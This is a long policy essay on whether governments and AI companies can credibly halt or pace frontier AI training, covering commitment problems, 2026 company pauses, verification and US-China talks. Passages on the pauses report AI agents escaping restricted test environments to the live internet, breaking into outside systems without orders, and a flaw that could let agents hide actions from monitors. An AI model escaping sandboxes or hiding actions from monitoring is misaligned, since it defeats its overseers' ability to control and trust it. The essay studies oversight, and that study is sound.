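A state can own part of a company and have almost no control over it. In 2025 the American government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9 per cent of its common stock and received no board seat. Trump has said he "might" take similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking. Without voting control, that stake would not let officials stop a training run, and it would give them a financial reason to let the run continue.

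A state can also control a company it doesn't own, as the Commerce Department did when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how such control could grow in stages. First the government requires reports and tests. Then it demands a say over risky releases or access to large training runs. After that it draws companies into classified work and decides who gets scarce chips and electricity. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

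According to The Cairo Review, the United States has entered the first stage, while China already has so much influence over its companies that it largely doesn't need to seize them. Beijing can direct chips, contracts and state partnerships while the founders keep their shares, and a takeover might drive away researchers it needs. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that American laboratories were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid harsher measures, after the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

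Losing researchers would matter less if the government only wanted to stop the work. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, discusses tacit knowledge, the practical skill that employees carry with them and cannot easily write down. A government that seized a laboratory to build better models would need that skill, so it would need the researchers to stay and cooperate. It could halt training without their cooperation, but would have to make sure they did not resume the work elsewhere.

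Contracts and chip allocations help enforce a slowdown only if officials use them for that purpose. A defence contract may give the government access to a laboratory's models but also make the armed forces dependent on the laboratory's next model. Forethought suggests keeping several companies but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable model. That body could refuse all of them on the same day, and the companies could still test one another's systems and publish the faults they found. However, the companies would still race up to the approved limit, and each would have a reason to lobby for raising it.

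## What stops a slowdown from being quietly dropped

A halt on AI training may have to last for years, during which the leaders who ordered it will face slower growth, impatient companies and rumours about foreign rivals. They could repeal the halt openly, or they could keep it on paper while letting inspections lapse or granting exceptions until little of it remains. Quiet abandonment is harder to fight than open repeal because nobody announces it.

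### The commitment problem

A ruler who can lift a halt as easily as he imposed it faces what economists call a commitment problem. Others can't rely on a promise that he can break without penalty, even if he is sincere today.

The best-known historical account is Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), which compares England before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, repaid late and dismissed judges who displeased them. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying much of what he owed. After the revolution the Crown depended on Parliament for taxes and could no longer remove judges at will. These limits made it a safer borrower. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to roughly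 half that by the end of the decade.

Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh disputed the timing in 2006, finding that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved mostly with wars. If they are right, people take a long time to trust a new constitution, and a government that created an independent AI regulator in a crisis could not expect companies to trust it at once.

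AI companies under a halt would be in much the same position as the Crown's lenders, and their doubts about whether the halt will last can help to shorten it. Each company can disband its training team and give up its reserved chips, or pay to keep both ready. Suppose that staying ready costs 30 million yuan a year and that a quick restart would be worth 100 million. If managers see a 10 per cent chance that the leaders will lift the halt within the year, readiness is worth 10 million on average, so they disband the team. If they see a 50 per cent chance, readiness is worth 50 million, so they keep it. A company that has kept its team has more reason to lobby for an early end to the halt, and its readiness makes the halt easier to end.

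Any halt that rests on one official's discretion can end whenever that official changes his mind, in a democracy as well as a dictatorship. The American commerce secretary, for example, lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic's models as easily as he had imposed them.

### Who could notice and object

Outsiders can make abandoning a slowdown politically damaging if they find out about it. An engineer may see a forbidden training job start and tell a journalist. A legislator can then summon the regulator to explain, and voters can punish the government.

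Courts offer more protection against an open repeal than against quiet non-enforcement. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. Two years later, in *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. An agency could therefore let an American halt lapse by not enforcing it, unless Congress wrote a clear duty to enforce it into the statute.

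Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people, who have something to lose if they fail to act, to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done. They developed this test for decisions to train or deploy AI, but it works equally well for a decision to end a halt. Someone has to learn that training has resumed, object before it is too late, and have the power to stop it again. The first three abilities matter most because nobody can reliably undo the release of a dangerous model.

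They want companies, funders and regulators to say publicly who inside the organisation can say no, who outside can check it, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check the results. An adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. They would accept an organisation's admission that it has never stopped anything, and would prefer that to a description of a process.

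They also compared fifty older safeguards and found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. One is the stock exchange rule that suspends trading when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A government could likewise write down the conditions for ending a halt before anyone is impatient to resume.

For now, though, they ask only for publication, not for a slowdown. Publication would make a retreat easier to detect, but a company could still end its pause and publish the name of the person who ended it. They postpone the contracts and laws that would give outsiders the power to stop the company.

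China would struggle to pass even the first parts of the test. Wang, the human rights researcher, argues that the country has no independent groups able to put pressure on AI policy. Since 2012 the government has crushed independent campaign groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. In the United States, parents sue chatbot companies, unions fight automation and environmental groups oppose data centres. Chinese users may complain online about fraud or lost jobs, but nobody can openly organise a campaign against the state and its technology companies. Wang cites a survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents and 35 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, but warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value because people see only what censors allow.

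Some criticism is published. Newspapers and websites widely discussed a court ruling that a company could not dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken his job. That case fitted the government's message about responsible innovation, whereas anyone who complained that the leadership had secretly let a laboratory resume dangerous training would be accusing the Party of breaking its word. Kanchwala notes that China has no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. Such a law could make a halt more visible, but it would not bind leaders who also control the courts.

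### What the companies paused in 2026

The fullest record of AI slowdowns in a democracy comes from pauses that companies imposed on themselves. The agents' break-ins during testing prompted several of these pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be capable of critical cyberattacks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety.

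| Company and month | What stopped | How long | When the company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | Two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | 31 August |
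| OpenAI, September | Most training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | The pause by 25 September, its end on 23 October |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining, the first and largest stage, for its next model | At least six weeks | 26 October, in its share-sale prospectus, with details on 30 November |

Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, the company said its largest run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later.

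The September pause ended even less visibly. OpenAI resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 22 days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause did achieve something. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that AI agents sent to test its defences had escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and that it had then repaired the weaknesses. But OpenAI set the standard for resuming, judged that it had met it, and chose when to announce the decision. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not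 verified the fixes.

Anthropic changed its position repeatedly within a year. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026, Semafor reported, it rewrote its policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In mid-August it maintained that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By the end of the month it had paused some training. The press noticed the February change at once, but no outsider could have prevented it.

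On 30 November, Dario Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and described it as a precaution to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei still considered halting AI progress "infeasible and undesirable".

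Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough to proceed. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. But the same post reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the delay more credible, because shareholders have a way to punish a lie. It doesn't give them a way to make the company wait, and many of them would prefer that it went ahead.

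The short pauses also had little visible effect on the supply of new models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models by 19 November. Most of the training for those models may have preceded the pauses, so a delay could still show up in 2027.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that they were making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They proposed that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. They favoured measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI has begun publishing its own perplexity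 figures, so outsiders may be able to see roughly how fast it is advancing. Altman and Brockman did not say who would stop a company from crossing a threshold before showing it had sufficient safeguards.

### Employees and embedded evaluators

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people working at leading AI companies published an open letter (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy from the same month, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

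The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, not the slowdown itself, so a company that carries on breaks no promise to them. The letter may matter more because it lets employees know that others share their concerns. One signatory, John Schulman, wrote that it helped make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. An engineer who sees a pause being abandoned is more likely to object if she knows that hundreds of colleagues are worried too. Employees have power because companies depend on their skills. In 2023, the threat of mass resignations at OpenAI brought Altman back, though in that case the staff used their power to reverse a decision to restrain their chief executive.

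Employees who speak to outsiders also take risks in a democracy. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been warning colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to monitor. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, gives both accounts. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers said nobody had told them in writing what they had mishandled.

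Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up either way. In an open letter, the three researchers feared that the company's messages about the case had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They were free to publish that letter, and legislators took notice. By contrast, Lao Dongyan, the Chinese law professor who criticised surveillance, lost her social media account.

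Embedded evaluators may be a better safeguard, since their jobs depend less on the company's goodwill. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give such outsiders permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether it was following its own rules (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic has since agreed to let METR's staff into its offices and internal systems, but told employees not to share some information, including model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. An evaluator inside Anthropic could plausibly notice if the company broke its 14-day rule, and could report it if the agreement allowed, but could not enforce the wait.

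Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a more powerful body. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes it as an industry-wide organisation that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

### American oversight

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does little to stop companies from quietly dropping a slowdown. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The following week he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". A company that abandoned the accord would embarrass itself and might annoy the president, which could seriously deter a company that wants government contracts. That deterrent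 would disappear if the president himself wanted the company to go faster.

Existing law offers some protection against a company lying about a pause. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised a pause while secretly training might face FTC action. Openly cancelling a pause would not be deceptive, so this power would not stop a company from doing so.

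Illinois's audit law has a similar limit if auditors measure a company against its own safety policy. They could catch a company that ignored its policy, but not one that rewrote it first, as Anthropic did in February. To catch that, auditors would need a standard that the company could not change by itself.

Congress could also override state laws. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that liability would be enough on its own. Amodei also wants a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to Tech Trenches, laboratories would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next.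 This would make a voluntary commitment legally binding, but Congress has not enacted it.

### When openness helps to end a halt

Courts, elections and lobbying can all work against a slowdown. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The change was public, but because the requirement rested on an executive order, nobody outside the White House could stop it. A statute would have lasted longer, but if it halted AI development, wealthy companies would have a reason to challenge it in court and finance its opponents at every election.

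An autocrat can keep an unpopular policy in place for longer than a democracy can. China kept zero-COVID, its policy of stamping out every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, from early 2020 to December 2022. Australia and New Zealand also tried to eliminate the virus but gave up about a year earlier. In spring 2022, Shanghai confined most of its 25 million people to their homes for around two months. When the head of the World Health Organization said that May that the policy was unsustainable, Chinese censors removed his remarks. Censorship can therefore help sustain a halt by silencing people who want to lift it, although it can also hide the halt's end.

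China's zero-COVID policy ended abruptly. Xi Jinping defended it before the Party congress on 16 October 2022, but on 11 November the government shortened quarantines. A fire in Urumqi killed ten people on 24 November, and many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. Protests followed in several cities, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the remaining rules. Researchers still disagree about how much the protests mattered, since the economy was suffering and Omicron was already spreading beyond officials' control.

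The Chinese government had not used the time it had gained to prepare for reopening. Only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Using university obituaries and internet searches, Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. Australia, by contrast, had published a plan in mid-2021 that tied each stage of reopening to the vaccination of 70 and then 80 per cent of people over 16. The difference suggests that a leadership able to hold a halt for three years may still end it badly, at a time forced on it by events.

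The Chinese government can retreat from regulation under little pressure when growth is at stake, as it did with video games. On 22 December 2023 the regulator published draft limits on spending in online games, including a ban on rewards for logging in every day. Tencent's shares fell by about 12 per cent that day and NetEase's by about 25 per cent. Within days the regulator promised to study the industry's concerns and approved 105 new games. Reuters reported in early January that the official in charge had lost his post, and by 23 January the draft was no longer on the regulator's website.

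Governments everywhere amend drafts after consultation, so this was less serious than abandoning a law. China also kept its stricter 2021 limits, which allow children about three hours of online games in a normal week. Those limits cost the companies little because children accounted for a small share of their revenue, whereas the 2023 draft threatened revenue from adults.

The gaming episode and the earlier easing on tech platforms also qualify Wang's account. Share prices in Hong Kong and New York do put outside pressure on Chinese leaders, who can't easily censor them. But investors mainly push for fewer restrictions. If Moonshot sells its shares in Hong Kong as planned, a halt on training would visibly lower their price within minutes. Lifting the halt would probably raise the price, and nobody in China could safely campaign to keep the halt in place.

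## Whether rivals would believe an opaque state

A government that halts frontier AI at home must also convince its rivals that the halt is real. If Washington suspected that a Chinese halt was a cover for secret training, American companies would keep going. As those companies pulled ahead, Chinese leaders would have a growing reason to abandon the halt, even if it had been genuine. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reasoned this way on 8 September 2026, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

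A state is opaque when outsiders find it hard to check what it is doing. An opaque state may be honest, but it has trouble proving that it is.

### Leaders who pay for breaking their word

The political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) explains why some leaders' threats are more credible than others' in military crises. A leader who publicly threatens a rival and then backs down may lose office for embarrassing the country. The political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment is called an audience cost. Leaders who face high audience costs avoid making threats they don't mean, so foreigners can take their threats more seriously. Fearon suggested that democracies are better able to make credible threats because voters can remove their leaders.

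Jessica Weeks questioned that advantage in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that senior party members or generals can also punish a leader, provided they can work together to remove him and foreigners can see that they might. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and his handling of the Cuban missile crisis was among his colleagues' grievances. In the military disputes Weeks examined, targets resisted threats from single-party regimes about as often as threats from democracies. They resisted more often when the threat came from a personalist regime, in which one man controls appointments and the security services.

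China is hard to place in this scheme. It is a single-party state, but Xi Jinping abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has filled the top posts with loyalists. The more personal his rule becomes, the fewer colleagues could punish him for breaking a promise, and foreigners can only guess how many still can.

The evidence for audience costs is also disputed. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected that the usual data on disputes contain few real threats. They counted only explicit demands backed by a threat of force and found no advantage for democracies.

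Even if Fearon is right about crises, his argument applies only partly to an AI halt. When a leader backs down from a threat, everyone can see it. A leader who secretly continues training faces no penalty at home unless somebody discovers it, and even then the public might applaud the leader for cheating to win.

### What an announcement is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a rival's mind. In an example with invented figures, the rival thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a state is really restraining its AI companies. A state that is restraining them would announce a halt with probability 0.9. A cheating state would announce one with probability 0.6, because it would like others to slow down.

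The rival multiplies the initial probability of each possibility by the chance that it would have led to an announcement, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for restraint and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for cheating. After the announcement, the probability of restraint is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. This is only slightly higher than the initial 0.5, because a cheating state would probably have made the announcement too.

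An inspection is better evidence if a cheating state would usually fail it. Suppose an honest state passes with probability 0.95 and a cheating state with probability 0.2. A pass then raises the probability of restraint from the 0.6 that the announcement produced to (0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.88. The table compares this with some weaker evidence, and each row below the first also starts from 0.6.

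| What the rival learns | Probability if restrained | Probability if cheating | Belief in restraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state announces a halt | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| It passes an inspection with wide access | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| It passes an inspection of sites it chose itself | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| A year passes without leaks, in an open country | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| A year passes without leaks, in a closed country | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.61 |

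The last two rows show the disadvantage of being opaque. If engineers can talk to journalists, their silence suggests that there is nothing to report, but if they would go to prison for talking, it provides almost no evidence, even when the state is keeping its promise. A closed state therefore needs a much better inspection than an open one to earn the same trust.

Audience costs would make a state that plans to cheat less likely to announce a halt. If they halved the probability that such a state makes the announcement, from 0.6 to 0.3, the announcement alone would raise rivals' belief that the halt is real to 0.75.

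How confident the rival must be depends on the stakes. If a mutual halt is worth 10 to the rival, being cheated is worth −40 and carrying on is worth 0, the rival should stop only if it puts the chance of restraint above 80 per cent. Of the evidence in the table, only the inspection with wide access would persuade it. But the honest state in this example fails inspection one time in twenty, and after a failure the rival would put the chance of restraint at only about 9 per cent. The two governments would therefore need an agreed way to investigate a suspicious result before either acted on it.

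### How much to let inspectors see

Governments usually don't get enough access to be sure that a rival is complying with an agreement, though in theory they could demand it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) explains why. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy to attack it. The state will refuse an agreement that exposes too much, and its rival won't accept one without enough access to check compliance. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both, so the two sides keep arming even though each would prefer a deal that worked.

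After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those services' buildings. Saddam had good reason to fear inspectors whether or not he was hiding weapons, so his obstruction of inspections was poor evidence of whether he had any.

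AI inspections could also expose secrets. To check whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, an inspector might need records that reveal a company's methods, the army's use of AI or weak points a saboteur could exploit. This problem is worse for a closed state, which has hidden more and needs more inspection before rivals will believe it. A secretive regime may also fear what inspectors would learn about its hold on power.

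### Three Soviet promises

The Soviet Union was an opaque state that repeatedly promised restraint. In March 1958 it announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the West did the same. It had just completed a series of tests, while the United States and Britain were about to begin theirs, so Western governments dismissed the offer as propaganda. All three countries had stopped testing by early November, as treaty talks opened in Geneva. They had not agreed on inspections, and the talks stalled partly over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow.

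The halt in nuclear testing lasted almost three years. Khrushchev had said the Soviet Union would not resume testing unless the West did, and France, which had not joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced it would start testing again, and two days later it exploded a bomb. Dozens more tests followed over the next two months, including that of the most powerful bomb ever tested. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing it while diplomats were still negotiating. The following March, President John F. Kennedy said Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

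No good evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union secretly tested nuclear weapons during the halt. It hurt its rivals by preparing in secret to resume testing and giving them almost no notice. An AI halt could fail in the same way if a state really did stop training but kept its chips, data and staff ready to restart without warning.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 without waiting for the United States to join him. In July 1986 American seismologists, working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up instruments at sites around the main Soviet test range in Kazakhstan, each roughly 200 kilometres away. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had agreed to this before the two governments had any such arrangement. The instruments would probably have detected a secret explosion of any military importance, so a government planning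 to cheat would have been unlikely to let them in.

Better verification removed one of Washington's objections to a joint halt but did not bring one about, because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing to develop new weapons and check old ones. It carried out more than 20 tests while the Soviet Union carried out none, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The openness was still useful later. The treaty on medium-range missiles that Gorbachev and Reagan signed in December 1987 let the United States station inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory for years, and in 1988 Soviet and American government teams measured explosions at each other's test sites. The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when it agreed to these measures, so such a state can choose to be less opaque, though the Soviet Union did so under an unusual leader who also wanted more openness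 at home.

The third promise was false. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, a network that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases such as plague and smallpox. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

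Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat before he moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed President Nixon when he ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. They assumed that it had only become more secret. Nixon had in fact ended the programme, and had announced this in a country with a free press, but he still did not reassure the rival it was most important to convince. The Soviet Union probably had other motives for continuing its own programme, since its military wanted the weapons and had little fear of discovery.

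### What could be checked in AI

A large data centre is easy to find, much as a nuclear explosion is easy to detect because it shakes the ground. But it is hard to tell from outside what the data centre is doing, and biological weapons pose a similar problem because a laboratory that grows plague can look much like one that makes vaccines.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty between the United States, China and others. It is the basis for Barnett's plan for chips and data centres. The draft would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored site.

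The two limits are consistent with each other. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak and might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Sixteen of them running continuously would need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use to a cheat. But even at the lowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, two years later the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in less than seven months, so inspectors would have to cover more and more small computing centres.

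Barnett suggests tracking new chips from the factory and building in a mechanism that keeps a chip from working until its location is verified. For existing sites, states could combine satellite images with records of power supply and chip purchases. This would give some assurance about sensitive sites without sending anyone inside.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A device could in principle confirm that a job was permitted without revealing the model or the data, which would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. But many of these tools have not yet been built or tested against a determined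 government.

Baker and colleagues regard the six approaches as largely independent, so a cheating state would have to evade all of them. If it had a 50 per cent chance of evading each, its chance of evading all six would be less than 2 per cent. But the three methods that depend on people work badly where people are afraid. If a closed state had a 90 per cent chance of evading each of those three, its overall chance would rise to about 9 per cent. China could probably compensate by accepting stricter controls on its hardware, though this would expose some of its secrets.

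Barnett suggests that if governments didn't trust the monitors, they could switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This is simple to check, but nobody could then use those chips, even to run harmless models. It also wouldn't cover chips the inspectors didn't know about.

Some things besides the deletion of a model would also remain hard or impossible to verify. An army may not let foreigners into a secret base where it keeps AI chips, and a government with no secret research programme would struggle to prove that it had none. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run across distant sites. Barnett thinks internet providers might notice the unusual traffic, though a skilled adversary could disguise it.

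American export policy may be making verification harder. Barnett wants chip-making to stay concentrated because a few factories are easier to watch. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington would license, as China tries to build its own supply. A separate Chinese industry would mean more factories to inspect, in a country where foreigners find inspection harder.

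Barnett finds some hope in START, the American-Soviet agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, because two governments that deeply distrusted each other accepted intrusive checks. He doubts that leaders today would accept checks that intrusive on AI. Missiles were also easier to inspect than AI, since inspectors could count them and they had no commercial use.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

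The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported discussions by 21 September, days before Xi arrived in Washington. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met to create the dialogue.

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026) but produced two smaller results. China's version of the outcomes lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The American text is nearly the same but uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (quoted in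 The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents have already broken into outside systems without orders. If American agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other. Days before the November meeting, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the line.

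The people at each end would also need information to report. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has stricter rules and fewer political obstacles, and its government has more power to demand the information. But it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies, with no specialised body for AI safety and no one office in charge of assembling the information.

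Bessent set out modest aims on 10 November. He expected the US and China to share good practice in testing models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, it could help later verification by giving their testers a common vocabulary.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither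 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the terms of the Bayesian example, this is weaker than an announcement because only one side has announced it.

Trump sent mixed signals. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulation, but VOA reported that in Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That same week, his Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad.

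The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but slow progress on a simpler matter suggests they shouldn't expect much from the meeting. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cited a report from the previous month that officials were still working on the memorandum, partly because the American side disagreed about it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

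Before the summit, the Center for American Progress had proposed going further. It wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as a security threat, as distinct from commercial competition, and to publish their research on controlling AI. It also wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. Such a briefing might build more trust than a general promise, because a government rarely discloses an embarrassing failure just to deceive someone.

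### Whether anyone should believe the United States

Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt the United States. In a post before the September talks, China's state broadcaster argued that the United States should first show that its rules bind its own companies, and should open its methods for identifying dangerous models to outside audit. The Center for American Progress considers most of this already done, since Washington has restricted American models and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But it also describes the administration's framework for vetting frontier models as a secret licensing system, and says that lawsuits are seeking its release. Until the framework is released, a Chinese analyst cannot look up what Washington has forbidden.

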